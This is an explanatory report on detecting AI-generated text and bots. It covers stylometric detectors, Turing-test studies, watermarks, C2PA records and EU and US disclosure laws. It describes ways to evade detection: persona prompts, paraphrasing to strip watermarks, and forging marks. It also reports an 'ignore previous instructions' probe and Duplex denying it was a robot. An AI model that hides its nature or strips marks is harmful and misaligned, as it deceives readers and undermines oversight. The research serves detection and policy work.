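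Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*. Even a text written entirely by a model contains passages that a person would have written the same way, such as "Thank you for your letter". In all four datasets they examined, they found some sentences that were identical in human and AI texts. If a share α of an AI's sentences follows the human distribution, the average total variation distance per sentence shrinks by a factor of 1 − α. By their formula, the number of independent sentences a detector needs grows in proportion to 1/(1 − α)², so it needs four times as many if half the sentences are human-like. A long essay can contain enough sentences, but a two-line comment may contain only human-like ones.

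### Naming the lab and the person

Desai and colleagues also asked models to name the lab behind stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by 34 models from 11 labs. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Fable 5.2 did so for nearly all of them. For the other eight labs, Fable 5.2 was right 35% of the time and Opus 5.5 only 20%. Even Fable 5.2 almost never named the exact model if it was new, doing so for one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

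The three best detectors wrongly attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, to Claude. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), which could pass on Claude's style. An investigator who relied on style would suspect the wrong company. Even a correct attribution identifies only the developer, and a lab with millions of customers may not know which one posted a given comment.

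The same models can identify people from their writing. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so the model could not have memorised the answers. It also gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments, and for 69% of those by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year. When it reported a confidence of at least 25%, it was right 87% of the time.

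This is a serious threat to privacy, because a forum that uses a frontier model to look for bots could also use it to unmask human members, including whistleblowers and survivors of abuse. Those members have few defences. The models refused fewer than 2% of the requests when the researchers queried them through a programming interface, and deleting old posts does not remove what a model has already learned from them. Having an AI paraphrase the Reddit comments reduced Opus 5.5's accuracy only from 17% to 10%. Paraphrasing would also turn a member's comment into AI prose, which a forum like r/changemyview forbids unless the member discloses it.

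People with little public writing are much harder to identify. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of only 4% of stories by people with no profile on Goodreads, a book-review site, and 2% of comments by Reddit users with no recent activity in the forum.

Models can also use what they know about a person's style to imitate it. Given only a username and the name of a forum, Opus 5.5 wrote two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit accounts. It then tried to name the account behind each imitation without being told whose style it copied. Among the 166 accounts that it knew well and had recognised from real comments, it identified 45% from at least one imitation. Nobody tested whether the imitations would fool a human reader, but the result suggests that AI could undermine schools' plans to compare essays with a profile of each student's style, at least for students who have published a lot.

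### Live conversation

People are far worse at telling AI from humans in conversation than detectors are on finished texts. The main evidence is a series of experiments, first reported in 2025, in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). In each game, a judge exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The judges and the people they talked to were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, who played 1,023 games in all.

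Some of the models received only a minimal prompt telling them to convince the judge that they were human. Others were also given the persona of an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. A later experiment with 205 new participants ran for fifteen minutes. It used GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

| AI witness | Judges who chose it as the human, 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
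|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |

If the AI were indistinguishable from the person, judges would choose it as the human half the time. The low scores for ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, show that most judges were trying and could recognise a crude machine. Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. They were fooled, but they were responding to a real difference, since reversing every verdict about this model would have made them right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen explain that the judges compared each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and the model fitted their idea of a person better than the actual people did.

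The persona made more difference than the extra ten minutes. Without it, GPT-4.5 fell from 73% to 36%, so the model could imitate a person convincingly but needed more instruction than the minimal prompt gave. An operator can supply a persona prompt with almost no effort.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, reduced their own part in writing the prompt by giving ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the game that human participants received and having it write its own instructions. The game was in Finnish, and they expected the model to fail because it would have seen less Finnish than English, especially colloquial Finnish. Participants asked at least three questions each and saw the two answers side by side. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were too uncertain to count. This small sample is compatible with a true accuracy as high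 as 65%, but it gives no sign that using Finnish helped the judges tell the model from a human.

Specialist knowledge might make AI easier to detect. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which the model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

AI systems are also easier to identify by voice. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a test of systems that hold spoken conversations. Listeners judged the most successful system to be human 38% of the time in English, compared with 87% for human speakers. In Chinese, the figures were 37% and 70%. The systems used older models such as GPT-4o, so the gap may have narrowed since.

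### Why people miss what detectors catch

GPTZero did much better than the human judges on Hager and colleagues' benchmark, which used transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The judges and the detector had the same conversations to work from, but the judges could also choose the questions. GPTZero's accuracy fell to 77% when it had to classify each witness separately, which is closer to a moderator's task than picking the human from a pair. That accuracy still implies a total variation distance of at least 0.55 between the human and AI transcripts, although most judges could not use the difference.

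The persona explains much of the gap. Human judges were right in 69% of the games where the AI had no persona and in 40% of those where it had one. Among the language models that read the transcripts, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 96% to 59% and GPT-5.5's from 93% to 58%. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed. Hager and colleagues explain that people and language models judge what a witness says and how coherent it is, which a persona is designed to change. GPTZero looks for statistical patterns in word choice, and many of those remain when the AI is told to sound like a shy student.

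The patterns are too subtle to find by counting words. A classifier that used only word frequencies was right 47% of the time, no better than guessing, while a small neural network trained on the full conversations reached 78%. However, the best detectors were newer than the models they identified and may have been trained on those models' outputs, so they might do less well against a newly released model.

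People also tend to look for the wrong things. In the Finnish test, half the participants began by judging the language, often treating colloquial words or a missing comma as signs of a person. Verdicts based on language were wrong more often than right, while participants did better with questions that probed known weaknesses of language models. Jones and Bergen's judges relied mostly on small talk. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried either approach.

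Experience with language models seems to help people identify AI articles more than AI chat partners. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), people labelled 300 articles as human or AI. Those who rarely used language models did badly and were overconfident, while five frequent users did very well, even when AI articles had been paraphrased or "humanised" to avoid detection. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted accuracy. In a short chat with a persona, an expert sees only a few lines in a style chosen to mislead her, instead of the hundreds of words in a familiar style that an article gives her.

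The fourth premise is therefore nearly true for an untrained person in a short typed chat, but false for a good detector given a page of ordinary AI prose. A moderator who relies on her own judgement has already lost most of her ability to tell AI comments from human ones. Software could restore some of it, though less if the operator has disguised the text or the comments are short.

### Whether capability brings convergence

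The necessity argument concerns whether AI output can be told apart from human output in the future as well as now. If greater capability always made AI output more human, detection would eventually fail, however accurate it is now. But several factors affect how distinguishable AI output is, and not all of them make detection harder.

Pretraining on human text makes a model write more like people, and Wu and colleagues' human-like sentences are one result. This effect may be weakening because the web now contains much AI-generated text. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that 31% of the text in a filtered collection of web pages from August 2026 was AI-generated. A model trained on such pages learns to predict both human and AI writing, which probably also helps it recognise AI text.

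Later training has the opposite effect because it gives each lab's models a house style. Desai and colleagues built profiles from the features that detectors cited when they named the right lab. In opinion pieces, GPT hedges its claims and relies on aphorisms, while Claude treats the opposing side charitably. Claude also puts spaces around dashes in news articles. Gemini uses many adjectives in stories and gives invented people in news articles the same few names. A developer could probably train much of this away, but most customers want clear and helpful answers and don't need text that passes as human-written.

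Capability can itself be a sign of AI. Turing's judges were supposed to expose the machine by finding something it could not do. In Jones and Bergen's games, some of the most accurate verdicts came from judges who identified the human by something that witness did not know. To pass as human, a model now has to hide much of its knowledge. This makes it less useful to the operator, who may be using AI because it does better than a person. The Zurich accounts, for example, were more useful for persuasion because they changed minds more often than ordinary users did.

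More capable models are also better at imitating someone when instructed to. Capability therefore gives developers and operators more control over how human the output looks, and whether it converges with human writing depends on what they want. Ordinary AI text can stay easy to recognise for years while disguised text becomes harder to recognise. This is a problem for oversight because the people with the strongest reasons to disguise an AI include those whom overseers most need to find.

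Finally, people who read AI text every day may pick up its phrases, which would lower TV even if the models stayed the same. This is hard to measure in published writing, because a phrase typical of AI could come from a writer who has adopted it or from a chatbot. Unscripted speech gives cleaner evidence, since speakers have to produce the words themselves.

Desai and colleagues' results show how hard the two explanations are to separate. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram considered human, compared with 0.01% of the older and better-documented human texts. The difference is about four articles. The journalists might have used AI without saying so, a newer model might have written something that Pangram missed, or the journalists might write more like a chatbot than they used to.

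The last possibility makes detectors harder to test. The safest way to ensure that a text is human-written is to choose one from before ChatGPT, as Epoch AI did. But a false positive rate measured on writing from 2021 may understate the rate for people who learned to write, or have spent years reading, since AI text became common.

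## Watermarks and signed records of origin

The differences that detectors find in AI text are side effects of training, and the next model may not have them. Developers can also add a difference on purpose, such as a watermark, which provides the observable difference that the third premise of the necessity argument requires, even if the output otherwise looks human. A signed record attached to a file does not require the content to differ from human work.

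### How a token watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random. Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced the best-known way of marking these choices in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A follow-up, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), sets out the steps:

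1. Software combines a secret key with the last few tokens to produce a number that looks random but is always the same for that key and those tokens.
2. The number determines which tokens are on the "green list" for this step, for example half of the vocabulary.
3. The model adds a bonus to the score of every green token, then picks a token in the usual way.
4. Later, a detector with the key rebuilds the green list for each position and counts the green tokens in the text. It does not need the model.

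Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where "grey" and "overcast" would fit about equally well. If "grey" is on the green list at that point, the model is more likely to choose it. The lists change with the preceding words, so the model might favour "overcast" elsewhere, and a reader would not see it prefer either word throughout. But when a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work has reached "Principia", only "Mathematica" will do, leaving the watermark no choice to influence. Factual passages and computer code offer fewer choices of word, so they carry less of a mark than an opinion piece.

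Now take a text of 200 words, treating each word as one token, and suppose that half of the vocabulary is green at every step. A person who does not know the key will use a green word about half the time, so the detector expects about 100 of them. By chance, the count will vary around 100 with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7.1. If the watermarked model chose green words 140 times, the detection score is

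z = (140 − 100)/7.1 ≈ 5.7

A text of *T* tokens, *G* of them green, has the score z = (*G* − γ*T*)/√(γ(1 − γ)*T*), where γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. The table shows how editing and length affect this score if the model picks green tokens 70% of the time.

| Text | Green words | Expected by chance | Score | Human texts that would score as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words, unedited | 140 | 100 | 5.7 | fewer than 1 in 100 million |
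| 200 words, half of them replaced by a person | 120 | 100 | 2.8 | about 1 in 350 |
| 50 words, unedited | 35 | 25 | 2.8 | about 1 in 300 |

The 70% is an illustration, and the real share depends on the size of the bonus and on how many open choices the text contains. Kirchenbauer and colleagues reached an average score above 5 with as few as 35 tokens, using a method that compares several continuations before choosing one. Pooling texts also helps, as it does for ordinary detectors. Four 50-word comments from the same account, each with 35 green words, have a combined score of 5.7.

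The style-based detectors that Liang and colleagues tested wrongly flagged many non-native writers because their writing shared a feature with AI text. A watermark avoids this problem because nobody's natural style resembles a secret random list. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) points out that a random key makes it possible to limit the false positive rate without knowing anything about how people write. A detector that flagged only scores above 4 would wrongly flag about one human text in 30,000. That is well below the one in 2,000 needed for 95% of flags to be correct in the earlier example, where 1% of essays came from AI.

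These figures assume that each word is separate evidence. A text that repeats one phrase many times violates that assumption, because the detector checks the phrase against the same green lists every time. A detector can avoid the problem by counting each repeated phrase only once.

### A mark that only the key holder can see

The bonus for green tokens slightly distorts the model's choices, so an outsider might be able to detect it. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) describes how outsiders without the key checked a commercial model for a green-list watermark. They used a test that Gloaguen and colleagues designed, which gives the model the same choice of words in many different contexts and looks for contexts that consistently make a word more or less likely.

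The test can be wrong in both directions. A model might tend to use a certain word in a certain context, and the tester could not tell this from a watermark. If the watermark depends on words outside the part the tester varies, the test will miss it. A regulator who wants to know whether a company watermarks its text would therefore do better to ask for access to the company's detector.

Christ, Gunn and Zamir went further in 2023 and designed a watermark that outsiders provably cannot find. Suppose a model gives "grey" a probability of 60% and "overcast" 40%. Ordinary software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "grey" if the number is below 0.6. The watermarking software does the same, except that it calculates the number from the secret key and the earlier text. An outsider still sees "grey" about 60% of the time, with no pattern. Someone with the key can recalculate the numbers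 and check that every word choice matches them.

A person who also wrote "grey" 60% of the time would agree with the key in only 52% of such choices. The chance of agreeing on all 20 choices would be about two in a million. In practice, a detector usually does not have the prompt, so it cannot reconstruct the model's exact probabilities. It tests for a weaker pattern, in which low numbers tend to go with one word and high numbers with the other, so it needs more text.

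If the same words always led to the same number, anyone who repeatedly asked the model the same question would notice that the answers hardly varied. Christ, Gunn and Zamir avoid this by leaving the beginning of each text unmarked until it contains enough random choices to be practically unique. The software then uses that beginning to calculate the later numbers. A reply that is too short or predictable to reach that point never receives a mark.

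According to Zhang and colleagues, the scheme's marked output is computationally indistinguishable from the model's unmarked output over the random choice of key, meaning that no feasible program can tell them apart. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions about which calculations are too hard to carry out. Proofs this strong still exist mostly for theoretical designs. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) presents two schemes, one efficient enough for practical use and one with a formal guarantee of undetectability.

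Undetectable watermarks show that distinguishability depends on the observer. If a model's unmarked output matched human writing exactly, the total variation distance between them would be 0. If the developer then added an undetectable watermark, a moderator without the key could still only guess whether text came from the model, even with a million comments and a large computer. The developer could use the key to identify a single page almost with certainty. The fourth premise of the necessity argument, that capable models remove the difference, would therefore be true for the moderator and false for the developer, even though both had the same text.

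But the mark does not hide the model's ordinary style, so a detector such as Pangram would recognise the text as easily with the mark as without it.

Anthropic's method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. SynthID-Text belongs to a family of watermarks that began with a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Like the scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir, Anthropic's method changes only the source of the random numbers. Anthropic explains this with an imagined game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of π instead of rolling dice. The game feels the same to them, but someone who knows π could later recognise its digits in the moves, like the observer in Turing's example.

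Google DeepMind tested the method on part of its Gemini chatbot's traffic and found no significant difference between users' ratings of marked and unmarked answers. This is good evidence that the mark doesn't harm quality, but it is much weaker than a proof that no program could detect the mark.

Keeping the key secret lets the developer control who can check a text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that, as of early December 2026, the company's text detector is in private preview. Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some businesses can apply to use it. A school could apply, but a volunteer moderator on r/changemyview does not clearly belong to any of these groups. Even with access, she would not learn who runs an account, because the mark contains no information about the user.

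### What a determined remover can do

Zhang and colleagues proved that, under two assumptions, no watermark can survive a determined attempt to remove it:

1. The remover can judge whether a changed answer is at least as good as the original.
2. The remover can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes can lead from one good answer to any other.

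They conclude that someone with a marked answer can then efficiently obtain another that is at least as good and that the detector will very probably not recognise. Doing this does not require the key or even a description of the watermark.

The result follows from the need for a low false positive rate. A detector that rarely flags human text must treat nearly all good answers to a given prompt as unmarked, so the marked answers are a small part of a much larger set of equally good ones. For a student, a different essay that would earn the same grade is just as useful as the one the AI wrote, even if its meaning differs. Previous research had mostly considered rewording, which is more restrictive because it must preserve the meaning.

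The first assumption is plausible because judging an answer is usually easier than writing one, and someone who can't judge it can ask a language model, perhaps the same one that produced it. The second fails when a question has only one good answer, but a watermark is impossible then too, since watermarking requires several acceptable answers to choose among. The theorem is hard to escape because the same range of acceptable answers that lets a developer insert a mark also lets someone else remove it. Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become more realistic as models improve, so this is one respect in which greater capability does favour concealment.

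They also removed three existing watermarks from the output of Llama 2, a 2023 model. For Kirchenbauer and colleagues' scheme, the average detection score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, a score that about one in 20 unmarked texts would reach by chance. When GPT-4 compared the new texts with the originals, it rated the originals only slightly better on average.

Tests suggest that removing a watermark is often easy, although the theorem does not show that removal takes little effort or that most people will attempt it. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) examined three text watermarks before and after a simple paraphrase. Among texts that the detector had first recognised, all lost their mark for two of the watermarks, and 58 of 59 did for the third, SynthID.

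The SynthID result is weak evidence about the systems that Google and Anthropic run, because the study used a configuration from MarkLLM, a research toolkit. That configuration recognised only 20% of marked texts even before paraphrasing. A separate 2025 test that the study cites found that the watermark survived much better. The SynthID detector still caught about 50% of texts after machine paraphrasing and 23% after translation.

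The same study found that the SynthID detector flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts, or 5.4%. A well-calibrated watermark detector can have a far lower false positive rate, so the problem is probably the threshold or the implementation rather than watermarking itself. An operator can get the low error rates calculated above only by setting a strict threshold and testing it. A court told only that a text is "watermarked", without the score and threshold, has little basis for judging how reliable that result is.

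Google DeepMind's developers reported that SynthID's image watermark survives common changes such as cropping and compression. But according to *Beyond Generation* (2026), Han and colleagues found that even basic alterations can weaken it.

Zhang and colleagues' theorem rules out a "strong" watermark, one that nobody can remove without making the output much worse, but they do not conclude that all watermarks are useless. A "weak" watermark only has to survive specified changes, and must at least identify copied and pasted text. It can help developers keep AI text out of their training data, trace a particular passage, or make cheating less convenient. A school could use one to catch students who hand in unedited AI answers, though current detectors already do this well. The watermark would matter more if models lost their recognisable style, because it would still work.

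### Reading a mark, or its absence

Anthropic explains that detecting its watermark in a text can show only that Claude was probably involved at some point, and cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. If someone writes a comment in Finnish and has Claude translate it, Claude chooses every word of the English version, so the whole comment carries the mark. It is less clear whether proofreading leaves a detectable mark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that proofreading can be enough to trigger the detector, while Anthropic explained two days later that a handful of corrections might be too few to register. A forum would need to decide whether translated or corrected comments break its rule on AI content before using the detector to enforce it.

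The absence of a mark is harder to interpret. Anthropic's detector recognises only Anthropic's key, so text it doesn't flag could be by a human, by another company's model, or by Claude and then rewritten. If a forum has 1,000 long comments, half of them from AI, and moderators can read a mark on 60% of the AI comments, they will identify 300. Of the remaining 700 comments, 200 will still be from AI, so an unmarked comment has a 29% chance of being AI, compared with 50% before the check. If only 10% of the AI comments carry a readable mark, the chance only falls to 47%.

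The easiest way to produce unmarked text is to use a model that has no watermark. Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own computer, because its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Users can also choose the software that selects the tokens, and nothing forces them to include a watermark. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, suggests "structural marking" for these models, which builds the mark into the model. But Puccetti notes that individuals can retrain open-weight models to change their behaviour, which could weaken such a mark.

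Watermarks can also be forged. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) lists several research groups that have learned to imitate a watermark, in some cases just by studying a model's output. A forger could make a threat appear to come from a company's model, or get a human writer accused of using AI. Gloaguen and colleagues have proposed a test to recognise some forgeries. At least one published forgery method relies on a detector's scores, which gives developers a reason to limit access to their detectors.

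Puccetti describes a tension between making a watermark hard to remove and making it hard to forge. If a watermark survives substantial editing, someone can insert "not" into a harmless marked paragraph and produce a claim that the model never made but that still carries its mark. A mark that broke at the slightest change would prevent this, but it would be very easy to remove.

### What a signed record proves

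The main standard for signed records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group behind it. Provenance is information about where content came from and how it was changed. When a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard, the camera calculates a hash, a short string that would come out differently if anyone altered the image. It puts the hash into a record with details such as the device and the time, and signs the record with a private cryptographic key. If the photographer later crops the picture, the editing software can add a signed record of that change.

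Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key and a certificate that identifies the signer. A valid signature shows that the record came from that signer and that neither the record nor the image has changed since. The public key cannot create signatures, so a company can let everyone check its records without helping forgers, which is rarely possible with watermark detectors.

The signer is usually the maker of the device or software. When Claude produces a PNG or JPEG file, Anthropic attaches a signed record stating that Claude made or processed it, with no information about the user. The record doesn't change the picture, so two files could contain identical images but have different records. The observer can identify the AI from the record, so in this case the third premise is wrong if "output" means the content alone.

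Someone could still use a C2PA camera to photograph a screen showing an AI-generated image. The camera would correctly sign the photograph as its own, and a viewer might wrongly conclude that the scene was real.

A missing signature proves very little. Anthropic lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the ways a file can lose its metadata, and many cameras never add any. Plain text cannot store a signed record, so a paragraph copied from a signed document into a Reddit comment loses its signature, though it would keep a watermark. Puccetti therefore recommends using both for most purposes, but notes that someone could still remove the signed record and then alter the watermarked text.

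C2PA can mark AI content or authenticate content from cameras and people. Someone who wants to pass off an AI image as a photograph has a reason to remove an AI label, whereas a photojournalist has a reason to keep her camera's signature because it helps show that her photograph is real. To defeat a system that authenticates real photographs, a deceiver would have to obtain a false signature, which is usually harder than removing a label.

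Authentication puts the burden of proof on honest people. If a witness films a police officer with an old phone, the video would have no signature, and viewers who had learned to distrust unsigned video might dismiss it. Authentication also works less well for writing than for photographs, because a camera can record that light reached its sensor, but no device records that a sentence came from a person's own thinking. A journalist can sign an article that a chatbot wrote, and her signature would show only that she vouches for it, though that may be enough to hold someone responsible.

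### The EU duty to mark AI content

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers, the companies that supply generative AI systems, to mark audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form so that software can detect them as AI-generated or altered. The article also requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI. According to the European Commission, the marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the marking duty applies to AI systems and not to the models inside them, so it also covers companies that build products on someone else's model.

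Deployers, the organisations and professionals that use these systems, must disclose deepfakes, meaning images, audio or video that falsely appear to show real people, places or events. They must also label AI text published to inform people about matters of public interest. They need not label the text if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so a newspaper can print an AI-drafted article without a label if an editor does both. Readers then get information about who is accountable for the text instead of what wrote it.

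The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, gave existing systems an extra four months to comply.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Providers must mark the output of newly launched systems, and deployers must label deepfakes and the relevant text |
| 2 December 2026 | Providers must also mark the output of systems launched before 2 August |
| 2 February 2027 | Signatories of the Code of Practice must make their watermark detectors interoperable |

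A company that breaks the marking rule faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that the rules also apply to American companies whose AI output is used in the EU.

The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on 10 June 2026 to show companies how to comply. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) describes its main technical requirements. Providers generally have to use at least two layers of marking, typically signed metadata and a watermark, because no single technique meets all four of the law's criteria. The IPTC, a standards body for news media, considers C2PA the only existing technology that fits the Code's description of signed metadata. Signatories also agree not to strip marks from content users put into their systems,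 as far as they can recognise them, and to forbid users from deliberately removing marks.

Free-form text needs only a watermark, since it cannot carry metadata, and text under 200 tokens (about 150 words) needs no mark. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the Code, said watermarking reduces quality only in very short texts. The exemption covers many forum comments, including those too short for ordinary detectors to judge well.

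Providers must also offer a way to detect their marks, in principle free of charge. A fact-checker may now have to try each company's detector. Signatories must fix this by February 2027, for example by routing queries through a common interface, operating a shared detector, or adding a public "signpost" that shows which detector to use. This would make it much easier to check for marks, but it would not help identify text from unmarked models.

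By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the Code, 103 of them for the section on providers, according to the European Commission (2026). The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, Midjourney and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot had not signed. Companies that have not signed must still obey the law if they supply systems in the EU, but they must show in some other way that their marking is adequate. The three Chinese developers matter particularly because they have published the weights of capable models, which people can run without any company's watermarking software.

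Marking is spreading quickly among the signatories. Anthropic's list in early December shows text watermarks for 19 Claude models, although the mark may be unreliable under some settings for six older ones. In July, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) named Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in Google's work on SynthID. Leading Western chatbots will therefore soon mark the text they write for ordinary users by default, if it is long enough.

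An invisible watermark helps a reader only if an app or website looks for it and displays the result. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge said, in a POLITICO report summarised by Uuk, that providers would have to work with platforms to make marks visible. He also pointed to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know that AI made it. Platforms that earn money from engagement therefore have a reason to keep the labels inconspicuous.

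The Code offers deployers three EU icons: one for fully AI-generated content, one for content that AI has modified, and a basic version that links to further information. In tests in several member states, people noticed and understood the icons better when the icons included a word such as "modified". Companies may use an equivalent label instead.

Little of this would have helped the moderators of r/changemyview. The duty to label text covers publications on matters of public interest, and a comment about a made-up personal history probably does not qualify. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a hobbyist who posts a chatbot's opinions across a forum has no duty to label them. The provider does not have to watermark comments shorter than 150 words either.

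## Rules that make bots say what they are

While marks and signatures give a reader information about content, a disclosure duty concerns the actor. It requires the operator, the person or company that puts a bot in front of the public, to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. If the operator complies, people know this even when no judge or detector could have worked it out.

Google's phone assistant Duplex shows why a duty to disclose might be necessary. In May 2018, Google demonstrated it making appointments in a voice that said "um" and "uh". After critics objected, Google promised a version with "disclosure built-in", according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. But Stanford HAI's *The Shibboleth Rule for Artificial Agents* (2021) recounts that Duplex claimed Irish heritage and denied being a robot when the *New York Times* tested it in 2019. If Duplex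 had opened each call by saying it was an automated service, the person who answered would not have had to work out whether it was human.

The third premise of the necessity argument is that identification needs an observable difference in output or behaviour. When a bot announces that it is a bot, the announcement is that difference. Whether it is made depends on the operator's willingness, however human the bot's voice sounds.

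### The shibboleth rule

A shibboleth is a word or custom that reveals which group someone belongs to. The shibboleth rule, proposed by seven Stanford researchers, would require every autonomous AI to identify itself whenever a person or another machine asks. The AI would answer with a cryptographic token, a piece of data that software can check, showing that it is an AI and which product it is. If the AI learns from its surroundings, the token would also contain a fingerprint of its ownership and training history, to help people work out who is responsible for it. Agent identifiers develop this part of the idea. The researchers describe their rule as very similar to "Turing's Red Flag", which Walsh proposed in 2016.

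If an AI discloses what it is only on request, people who don't think to ask won't be told. The users of r/changemyview never raised concerns about AI authorship, so few of them would have asked for a token. The Stanford group left open whether some AIs should identify themselves unprompted, and whether the rule could help with bots that post on social media without talking to anyone in particular.

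The researchers expected side effects. Complaints from users who knew they were dealing with an AI might keep AIs out of some jobs they could lawfully do. Companies might sell "fully human" service as a luxury, though some customers might come to prefer a tirelessly polite AI. An AI crisis counsellor might be effective only if the caller believed it was human, and the researchers did not settle whether hiding the truth would then be ethical. They also worried that human callers would pretend to be bots to escape blame, so the tokens would have to be hard to obtain by fraud.

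The rule applies to agents that function autonomously, so mixed cases are difficult too. A customer service worker might type a few words and let a model turn them into polished prose, or supervise several chatbots at once. It is unclear whether the rule covers either arrangement.

*The Shibboleth Rule* relies on the idea that people adjust well once they know for certain whether they face a human or an AI, but it offers no experiment to support this. The Zurich study doesn't test the idea either, because all of its accounts passed as ordinary users. Without a group of disclosed bots for comparison, the study can't show how much of the accounts' 18% success rate depended on hiding that they were bots.

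### What the laws require

Legislators have mostly chosen to require that bots be disclosed without anyone having to ask, but they differ on who must disclose and when. The newest proposal is the *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress numbered H.R. 9915 in the House.

| Rule | Who must comply | What triggers the duty | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Providers of AI systems | The system is meant to interact directly with people, unless it is obviously an AI | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | In force since August 2026 |
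| California's bot law, SB 1001 | Anyone who uses a bot online | Intent to mislead people in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote | None of its own | In force since July 2019 |
| Companion chatbot laws of 12 US states | Operators that offer the chatbot to the public | A user talks to a chatbot that the law covers | Varies; up to $15,000 a day in New York | In force in three states, nine to follow in 2027 |
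| H.R. 9915 | Anyone who deploys a bot or has someone else do so | Undisclosed access likely to harm a website, or posing as a human user in connection with generative AI | Up to $53,000 per violation | Not yet law |

The EU duty concerns how a provider builds its system. William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* reports that the Commission's guidelines give chatbots, voice assistants and bots on social networks as examples, and interpret the exception for obvious cases narrowly. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* explains that people must get the information by their first interaction. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's guide, *Interaktivni sistemi UI, ki so v neposredni interakciji s fizičnimi osebami*, adds that the duty applies only when the system communicates directly with the person. The rule therefore probably doesn't cover someone who copies a chatbot's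 answers into a forum by hand, because the chatbot communicates directly with her and not with her readers.

California's bill originally covered any social bot that communicated with people online. The final law applies only to deception for commercial or electoral ends, and only to accounts where "all or substantially all of the actions or posts" do not come from a person. An opinion piece, *A New Law Makes Bots Identify Themselves*, objects that malicious accounts are often only partly automated, especially while their operators build a believable history. The Zurich accounts might have fallen outside the law for the same reason, since a researcher reviewed every comment. Changing a stranger's opinion is also not in itself a commercial or electoral purpose. The 2018 text sets no penalty, so enforcement falls to the state's general unfair competition law.

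The state companion laws respond to a different danger, that people form attachments to chatbots. In support of a proposed federal law to protect older users, *Kelly Introduces Bipartisan Senior Chatbot Protection Act* (Office of Sen. Kelly) cites a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man who died while travelling to meet a Meta AI chatbot he believed was a real woman.

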